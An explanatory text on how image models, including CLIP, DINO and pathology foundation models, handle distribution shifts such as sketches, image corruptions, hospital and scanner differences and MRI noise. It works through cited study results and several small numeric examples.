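Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the caption of a mug. With a scale factor of 10, these similarities become 3 and 1, and the correct caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. Training lowers the loss by moving the dog picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the mug caption's.

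CLIP can classify a picture without labelled examples of the classes by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow". This is called zero-shot classification.

### CLIP's results in 2021

The original CLIP networks lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half as much as most ImageNet networks did, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

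The difference was much larger on drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP networks scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same classes. Based on the trend among networks trained on ImageNet, even one that scored 68.3% on ImageNet would get only about 14% of the sketches right.

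Later networks such as SigLIP 2 trained on much larger datasets, with more than 40 billion image-text pairs, as Siméoni, Vo and colleagues note in *DINOv3* (2025). The cause of CLIP's advantage still matters for these successors because they learn from web images in a similar way.

### Captions, loss or images

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the loss. Taori and colleagues' experiments with parts of ImageNet had already ruled out the first.

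To test how captions affect robustness, researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one model on the captions with CLIP's loss and another, using the same image network, on the class labels. On most shifts both followed roughly the same trend line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

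The networks in this experiment were not very good. The one trained on captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, and differences in robustness are hard to see at such low scores.

A second experiment used 14.8 million captioned pictures from YFCC, the Flickr collection, and removed most of the language instead.

1. The researchers trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that gives two altered copies of one picture similar features and different pictures different features.
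2. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose caption named exactly one class.
3. They fine-tuned the network on these pictures, with the class name as the label.

This network, which learned from captions only through a word search, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP network trained on all 14.8 million pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Despite this difference in training, both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

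CLIP's accuracy varied considerably across more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names. Combinations raised its effective robustness only when they lowered its accuracy, and by no more than mixing in random answers would. Networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR or similar methods had little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against CLIP's contrastive loss as the explanation for its robustness.

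Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness and attribute the effect to their diversity. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways and the comparison doesn't separate diversity from other differences, such as the presence of drawings. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question whether the loss, the training set or the captions made CLIP robust.

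### Removing pictures close to the test set

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training images, so researchers often use the public LAION collection. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate in LAION, but 35% of those with no similar picture there.

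These figures don't prove that the duplicates helped, since widely copied sketches may also be clearer than others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed LAION pictures that resembled the test pictures and retrained the network. They measured similarity by the cosine between features from an existing CLIP network. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. No test picture then had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

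The starting dataset combined ImageNet's training set with the roughly 200 million LAION images that remained after duplicates within LAION were removed. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Training pictures | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
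| Without those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the pictures close to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, a relative drop of 11%. The network was still about 30 points more accurate than expected from the trend among networks trained on ImageNet. Close copies of the test pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

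But this procedure removes individual pictures rather than all sketches. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs from the training set but leaves sketches of cats and chairs. The network can still learn what sketches look like and combine that with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility, but thought that a whole kind of image was too difficult to define for a fair test.

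### Removing a whole kind of picture

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures preserve fine surface texture, as photographs do. Renditions, such as sketches and cartoons, have flat or simplified textures. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and set the confidence threshold to give 98% precision on a validation set.

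With this strict threshold, they extracted 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions from the 200 million. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the training pictures that remained in the 2023 experiment, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

The test sets also needed cleaning, since only 53% of the images in ImageNet-R were clearly renditions and about 4% were clearly natural. The next table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP networks trained on 57 million images each. The natural column is an average over five test sets, and the rendition column is an average over seven.

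| Training pictures | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A network trained without renditions was 45% as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample of LAION. The figure was around 40% on most individual test sets and hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. The network trained on natural images looked better on the original, uncleaned test sets, where its accuracy was 22.0%.

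The results of the two studies are consistent if a network mainly needs training images in the same style as the test images, and not of the same object in that style. One study deleted the sketches closest to the test set, which left millions of others. Accuracy fell by more than half when the other study deleted nearly all renditions.

How much of CLIP's robustness remained depended on the shift. On three test sets of new photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet (household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints), the network trained on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. On sketches and other renditions, it lost most of its advantage over the trend of ImageNet networks. The variety of web photographs thus seems to help with other photographs but only weakly with drawings.

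Training on photographs transfers a little to renditions. Networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But even a small number of renditions helped more than a large number of additional photographs.

Two features of the design could distort the 17.8% in opposite directions. Some drawings may have remained in the training data, because about 5% of the pictures the classifier selected as natural from a separate test sample were something else. The researchers also didn't balance the objects in the two sets. If dragons, for example, appear mostly in drawings, removing the drawings also removes the dragons, and part of the loss comes from missing objects instead of a missing style.

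### Distortions that are rare on the web

Artificial corruptions have a similar problem. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, is no longer unfamiliar to networks trained there. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, replaced it with six stranger distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar average colour.
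- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short strokes.
- Glitch shifts regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other pictures.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the strengths. Random guessing would give 6.25%. The CLIP network was trained on LAION and then on ImageNet labels, and the ResNet-50 only on ImageNet.

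| Distortion | ResNet-50 | CLIP network | Best network (EVA) | Best person | CLIP network after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 58.0 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | 20.8 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 78.7 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.2 | 63.4 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 89.8 |
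| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 67.4 |
| Average | 19.9 | 57.3 | 67.5 | 55.2 | 87.7 |

The CLIP network classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, and the distortions lowered its accuracy by 42 points. The same network reached 87.7% after fine-tuning on 336,000 distorted training pictures, so the distorted pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them. As with the sketches, accuracy depended heavily on whether the network had been trained on the same kind of image.

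Exposure alone doesn't explain why the CLIP network was far ahead of the ResNet-50 on distortions that neither had seen much of. Size and design probably account for part of the difference. BEiT v2, a large transformer trained on ImageNet pictures, reached 47.7%, but it also depends indirectly on web images because its training targets come from CLIP features.

It is also uncertain how rare the distortions are on the web. Li and colleagues compared image collections using FID, a distance based on the mean and covariance of their CLIP features. LAION was about 70 away from LAION-C and about 40 away from ImageNet-C. LAION-C's distortions therefore change the features more, but similar pictures could still be on the web. A public program for making glitch images inspired the glitch effect, and some of that program's output is probably online.

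The 19 people in the comparison saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Networks did much better than people on the stickers and shapes, which covered over 60% of the object even at the weakest setting. Li and colleagues suspect the networks recognised the visible background. Relying on the background works on ImageNet, where fish are usually in water or in somebody's hands, but would fail in a collection with other backgrounds.

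### How DINO networks learn without labels

The captions used to train CLIP connect photographs of a dog with drawings of one, since the captions for both may contain the word "dog". DINO networks, the other common type of web-trained network, learn from images alone.

1. The program cuts several large and small crops from one picture and alters their colour and sharpness.
2. Two networks of the same design, called the student and the teacher, turn a crop into probabilities for thousands of unnamed categories. The teacher receives only the large crops.
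3. Training changes the student so that its probabilities match the teacher's for a different crop of the same picture. The loss is −Σ tᵢ ln sᵢ, where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category i.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly. After each step they might become 99.6% of their old value plus 0.4% of the student's.

Suppose there are two categories, and the teacher gives (0.9, 0.1) for one crop while the student gives (0.6, 0.4) for another. The loss is −0.9 × ln 0.6 − 0.1 × ln 0.4 = 0.55. If the student also gave (0.9, 0.1), the loss would fall to 0.33, its minimum for this teacher output.

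Both networks could reach a low loss by putting every picture in the same category. To prevent this, the program adjusts the teacher's output so that no category dominates. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also hide some patches from the student and train it to predict the teacher's output for them, which improves the features of individual patches.

This procedure never pairs a photograph of a dog with a drawing of one, so their features end up close together only if the network uses properties that both share, such as outlines.

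Siméoni and colleagues scaled the method up to a network with 7 billion weights, trained on more than a billion images. Beyond a certain network size, long training made the patch features worse. To counter this, they used Gram anchoring, which penalises differences between the network's similarities among an image's patches and those from an earlier version of the network. They then trained smaller networks to imitate the large one.

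### Web images against satellite images

DINOv3 allows a more direct test of dependence on training data, because Siméoni and colleagues trained one version on web images and another on satellite images. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that the satellite version did worse than the web version on GEO-Bench, a set of classification and segmentation tasks for satellite images. The opposite result would be expected if a network had to be trained on images similar to those it is later used on.

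The web version of DINOv3 also beat established networks that other groups had built for satellite data. It received only red, green and blue, while those networks received all available wavelength bands.

This does not necessarily contradict the experiment with renditions, because the web contains aerial photographs and maps. The web version was probably trained on similar images, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed drawings from their training data. The two training collections also differ in size and variety. A satellite collection has many fields and roofs but few of the other shapes and textures that a network can learn from. The result shows that a large, mixed collection can be better than a specialised one, but not that a network can do without images from the target domain.

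It also covers only one set of tasks. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted linear probes to frozen features from a web-trained DINOv3 with 307 million weights. The probe classified 97.5% of the satellite images in EuroSAT correctly, but that test is easy, since an older transformer trained on labelled photographs got 96.5%. On RxRx1, where the task is to identify the genetic treatment a group of cells received, the DINOv3 probe was right for 5.1% of the microscope images. RxRx1 has more than a thousand classes and is hard for any network, but training on web images clearly doesn't produce ready-made features for it. Researchers in pathology have trained their own networks with DINO's method.

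### Camera traces in image search

Ramos and colleagues found that frozen features contain traces of image compression and of the camera used. These traces also affect image search, where a program ranks a collection by similarity to a query picture. The same query can give good results in one collection and poor results in another that pairs subjects with cameras differently.

The training method may affect how strong the traces are. DINO trains a network to ignore colour and blur by altering them in its image crops, while CLIP's training on captions encourages this only indirectly. Liu and colleagues' tests of image edits give this idea mixed support, since JPEG compression shifted CLIP's features more than DINOv2's, but poor focus shifted DINOv2's more.

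### Which layer to use

When Csurka and colleagues moved networks from tobacco documents to other collections, the last layers transferred worst. People who use web-trained transformers frozen usually take the output of the last block, so it matters whether the same is true of these networks. Odonnat and colleagues compared that output with features from earlier blocks and from eight different steps within each block, across 270 combinations of 15 networks and 18 datasets.

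The best location beat the usual one by up to 10 points, and the gain tended to be larger on datasets where the usual probes made more errors (a rank correlation of 0.87). The paper interprets those errors as a sign of distance from the training images. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is right for 99.7% of the pictures can gain at most 0.3 points.

The pattern can reverse when improvement is measured by the share of errors removed. For the older transformer, the best location raised accuracy on pictures of flowers from 89.9% to 95.3%, removing 53% of the errors. On Quickdraw, a collection of quick sketches, it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.6%, removing 7% of the errors.

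A controlled test gives better evidence. The researchers trained probes on CIFAR-10's small photographs and tested them on copies with noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. As the corruption became stronger, the best location for a probe moved to earlier blocks. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain this change, but it fits the idea that later blocks combine simple features in ways that suit the training images, so corruption does more harm there.

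Across all datasets, the last block was still the best more often than any other. Taking features from a different step within that block often helped more than moving to an earlier block. Odonnat and colleagues recommend the activations inside the last block's feed-forward part, which improved accuracy in 64% of the combinations. These vectors are usually longer than the block's output, so the probe has more weights to fit, which may explain some of the improvement.

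The best location is harder to identify in advance, because Odonnat and colleagues found it by comparing accuracy on the test images. Their fixed recommendation raised DINOv3's accuracy on wildlife-camera images from 67.1% to 72.9%, but lowered it on aircraft models from 78.9% to 77.1%. A user needs some labelled target images to find out whether the recommendation helps.

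## Medical images from different hospitals and scanners

Hospitals differ in their machines, their patients and how their doctors describe what they see. A classifier trained at one hospital and used at another can face changes in images, class proportions and labels at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured the combined effect of these changes on pneumonia detection in chest X-rays.

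### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The researchers took 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

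| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH's images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 lower than the NIH network. On Indiana's images, neither network scored significantly lower than it did on new images from its own hospital, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss.

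The 0.931 for the network trained on both hospitals is misleading. On each hospital's images separately, this network did about as well as the one trained only on that hospital. It did better only on the pooled test, where it could use the difference in disease rates between the hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's.

At those rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test combine a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A program that uses only the hospital, ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images, gets all of these pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that it would reach an AUC of 0.861.

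A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on a sample of NIH images the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from an average of 36 of 49 image regions taken separately.

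Departments within one hospital can also have their own signatures. Another network identified without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### The shortcut in numbers

A hospital's signature can be present without a network relying on it, but relying on it helps the network predict disease when rates differ greatly between the training hospitals. Suppose hospital A supplies 300 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 500, 5 of them with pneumonia. At both hospitals, a visible shadow appears in 80% of pneumonia images and 20% of the others.

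| Image | With pneumonia | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shadow | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| A, no shadow | 20 | 160 | 0.125 |
| B, shadow | 4 | 99 | 0.04 |
| B, no shadow | 1 | 396 | 0.0025 |

Ranking the pooled images by the last column gives the highest AUC, 0.92, compared with 0.80 for ranking by shadow alone. This ranking places an image from A with clear lungs above an image from B with a shadow. Within either hospital, both rankings have an AUC of 0.80, so testing A and B separately would not reveal the shortcut.

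Now suppose a third hospital has both kinds of scanner, so half its images resemble A's and half resemble B's, and the choice of scanner there is unrelated to the disease. A ranking by shadow still reaches 0.80, but the ranking learned from A and B falls to 0.65. If all the hospital's images resembled A's, the shortcut would do no harm, because it would raise all scores equally.

Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by drawing five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

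| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal rates raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score in all four cases. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had too few pneumonia cases for precise scores. The 95% confidence intervals for Indiana run from 0.645 to 0.819 for equal rates and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme set. The network trained on all the original images from both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three in the first table, perhaps because the benefit of more varied training images outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

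Some of the difference in disease rates came from how the images were labeled. Mount Sinai's images counted as positive even when a radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. Removing hospital information from the features is not a simple remedy, because aligning features across hospitals can mix up the classes when their proportions differ this much.

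### Radiomic features and scanner settings

Radiomic features are the hand-crafted descriptors of medical imaging. A doctor or a program outlines a region such as a tumour, and fixed formulas compute three main groups of numbers from it. Intensity features describe the distribution of brightness, such as its mean and spread. Shape features include the region's volume and how close it is to a sphere. Texture features describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related.

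Hand-crafted features have no fitted weights, but their values can still change with the scanner. A CT scanner computes its image from X-ray measurements, and the operator chooses how strongly this reconstruction smooths the image. Suppose a row of pixels in a tumour repeats the values 40, 40, 60, 60. Contrast, a common texture feature, is the average squared difference between neighbours, here (0² + 20² + 0² + 20²) / 4 = 200. A smoother reconstruction might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The row becomes 45, 45, 55, 55, and contrast falls to 50, while the mean pixel value stays at 50.

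A program that compared these two scans could conclude that the tumour's texture had changed, when only a setting had changed. SIFT's normalisation divides by a constant, which cancels a change of contrast but can't undo smoothing, because smoothing removes fine detail more than coarse detail. Shape features depend on brightness only through the outline, but they can still change if a blurred edge leads the doctor or program to draw that outline in a different place.

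Researchers find out which features change by scanning a phantom, an object made of known, stable materials, on several machines or with several settings. They also scan patients twice within a short time. A phantom isolates the machine's effect, but its plastic or rubber may not respond to a change in settings as tissue does. Repeat scans use real tissue, but their results also reflect differences in breathing, position and the newly drawn outline.

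One standard measure of repeatability is the concordance correlation coefficient,

2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²).

Suppose a feature gives three tumours the values 10, 20 and 30 on one scanner and 20, 30 and 40 on another. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the order and spacing are the same. The variances and the covariance are all 66.7, so the concordance coefficient is 133.3 / (133.3 + 100) = 0.57. A threshold for "high" fitted on the first scanner would be 10 too low on the second.

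### ComBat and what it can remove

ComBat, a method first developed for gene measurements, corrects such offsets after the features have been computed. For each feature, it models the value y of patient j at site i as

yᵢⱼ = α + βxᵢⱼ + γᵢ + δᵢεᵢⱼ.

Here α is the overall average, and x contains known properties of the patient, such as age or diagnosis, whose effect is β. The site adds an offset γᵢ and multiplies the remaining variation ε by δᵢ. ComBat estimates these quantities and computes the corrected value

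y*ᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − α − βxᵢⱼ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + βxᵢⱼ.

When a site has few patients, its estimates for a single feature are unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards the values typical of that site's other features. Without that pull, the offsets in the example with three tumours are −5 and +5, and both scanners' values become 15, 25 and 35.

This works because both scanners imaged the same tumours. Suppose instead that two hospitals have identical scanners but different patients, and a feature is 30 for aggressive tumours and 10 for slow-growing ones. At the first hospital 80% of tumours are aggressive, so the feature averages 26. At the second 20% are, so it averages 14. If x doesn't include the tumour type, ComBat treats the difference as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 20. Aggressive tumours then have the value 24 at the first hospital and 36 at the second. The correction has created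 a difference between hospitals for the same type of tumour, and it has removed the real difference between their averages.

Including the tumour type in x avoids this, provided each hospital has some tumours of both types. If one hospital had only aggressive tumours and the other only slow-growing ones, no calculation could separate β from γ. A diagnostic program also can't use a new patient's tumour type, because that is what it has to predict. In addition, ComBat needs a group of images from each new hospital before it can estimate that hospital's offset.

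### The medical centre in pathology features

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and examine them under a microscope or as digital scans. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan the tissue. Developers train pathology foundation models without labels on large collections of these scans. One might expect such varied training data to make the models insensitive to differences between laboratories.

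De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, though not every centre supplied every type. A linear classifier using frozen features from Phikon-v2 correctly identified the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83.0%. With features from UNI2-h, the figures were 96.0% and 75.4%.

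They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1. UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

De Jong and colleagues showed how the centre caused errors by examining misclassified patches for two cancer types with patches from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that voted for the wrong type would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

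*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres. Every model showed robustness deficits on the paper's benchmark, PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, the centre could be predicted from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. BIFOLD also describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

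PathoROB uses a revised index,

SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 20 share both its class and its centre, 10 only the class, 15 only the centre, and 5 neither. The original index is (20 + 10) / (20 + 15) = 0.86, and the revised one is 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.40. A value of 1 on the first corresponds to 0.5 on the second, because both mean that SO equals OS.

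*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports scores on the revised index from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. More data seems to help, but models trained on more data also tend to differ in size and training method.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) objects that the index gives only one pooled score, which can hide a small group of patches with very poor results. The index also silently drops patches that have neither kind of neighbour it counts, so two models may be compared on different patches. The paper proposes a score for each patch instead, and finds that this score ranks 20 models similarly on three benchmarks.

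Pathology models appear more robust in tests that don't focus on the medical centre. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models with ordinary ResNets under eleven realistic image changes. The pathology models were consistently more robust, though the largest were no better than medium-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found the models encouragingly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

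### The same patient on several scanners

In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used eight foundation models to test whether a centre's signature changes patients' results. They trained classifiers on the models' frozen features to predict survival in colorectal cancer, then applied them to slides from 2,875 other patients. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain. A Norwegian laboratory stained a second slide from the same tumour and scanned it on five machines.

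With six of the models, two scans from the same patient received the same predicted class 90% to 93% of the time. Agreement was about 86% with Phikon-v2 and 80% with Hibou-L. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the tissue, because the British and Norwegian slides held different slices of the tumour. But the five Norwegian scans show the same slice, and Henriksen and colleagues found substantial differences between scanners there too.

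The scanner's trace was also consistent across patient groups. A linear probe trained to recognise the five scanners on one trial's slides identified them on another trial's slides with 98.6% to 100% accuracy. A model can therefore easily exploit the trace, but a correction learned on some patients may also work for others.

### Repairing the features or the classifier

Stain normalisation, the oldest remedy, recolours every slide to match a reference. It can't remove differences in sharpness or compression, and it may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues combined it with batch correction, the family of methods that includes ComBat, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that this didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. Other corrections and more robust models reduced diagnostic errors considerably but didn't eliminate them either.

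Henriksen and colleagues left the foundation models unchanged and retrained the classifiers on top. They used scans of the same slices from several scanners and added two terms to the training loss. The first term pulls together the features of the same spot on different scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. The second penalises differences between the final scores. Agreement between a patient's scans rose above 95% for six of the eight models.

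In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the repair raised agreement for Virchow2 from 83% to 97% and AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Weighting the added terms too heavily made scores still more consistent but lowered accuracy. The best weight varied widely between models and tasks, so users probably need labelled images to choose it.

Two other groups changed the foundation models themselves. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). They work at a company, Waiv, and don't disclose their procedure, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which proposes an open alternative called SPECTRA.

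SPECTRA uses slices of 46 kinds of tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners.

1. The program picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. For a patch from the first combination, it computes the similarity to all 900 patches from the second.
3. Training raises the similarity to the patch from the same location relative to the other 899, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions.

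All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising either doesn't help find the right patch. Training changes only small added sets of weights, less than 5% of the model's size.

| Model | Index before | After Filiot and colleagues' method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
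| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

(The first column gives Filiot and colleagues' measurements. SPECTRA's own starting values differ by up to 0.011.)

After Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2, its index on patches from Dutch hospitals rose from 0.019 to 0.702, although the fine-tuning had used no images from those hospitals. The model's features had previously clustered by hospital, with no relation to cancer, but after fine-tuning they clustered by the presence of cancer instead.

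SPECTRA's gains on the index are somewhat optimistic, because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Classification improved much less than the index did. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, changed by between −0.5 and +0.3 percentage points. The classifier may already have been right because it could use neighbours from the patient's own centre, which would not be available for a new hospital. Independent tests provide stronger evidence for SPECTRA. It improved average performance at predicting gene activity and at classifying whole slides for all seven models it was applied to, although some models' confidence became less accurate.

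### A fixed basis and a pretrained network on MRI scans

*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (Roberts, John and colleagues, 2026) compares a partly fixed descriptor with a fully learned one on brain scans. The spectral vision transformer represents the whole scan as a weighted sum of fixed patterns and processes the weights, rather than cutting the scan into patches.

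The task was to predict a person's sex from an MRI scan, using a dataset of 566 scans. The spectral transformer used 64 patterns computed by PCA from the training scans, without labels. This basis is fitted to data but fixed during training, like the PCA step before a Fisher vector. The comparison model was a convolutional network pretrained on the much larger UK Biobank collection.

Both models trained on clean scans. Roberts and colleagues then added noise only to the test scans, using the formula

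noisy value = √((v + n₁)² + n₂²),

where v is the original brightness and n₁ and n₂ are random. This Rician noise arises because MRI machines measure two components and combine them into one brightness. The table shows AUC, with signal-to-noise ratios in the first column.

| Test scans | Pretrained network | Spectral transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| 9 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.930 |
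| 1 | 0.479 | 0.883 |
| 1/4 | 0.308 | 0.795 |
| 1/9 | 0.454 | 0.747 |

The pretrained network outperformed the spectral transformer down to a ratio of 4, then fell to chance level or below, while the transformer declined slowly. Averaging over many pixels probably explains much of this. Suppose a pattern is +1 in half of 10,000 pixels and −1 in the rest, and a scan contains this pattern plus noise with a standard deviation of 4 in each pixel. Multiplying the scan by the pattern pixel by pixel and summing the products gives a signal of 10,000, while the noise adds up to only about 4 × √10,000 = 400. In a convolutional network, noise can distort the responses of the small early filters before later layers average them.

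The reversal occurs under severe noise. Little of the brain remains visible below a ratio of 1, and doctors would normally repeat such a scan. The comparison also left out the obvious remedy, a pretrained network whose training included noisy images. Roberts and colleagues point out that the experiment changes the test images but not the site or the population.

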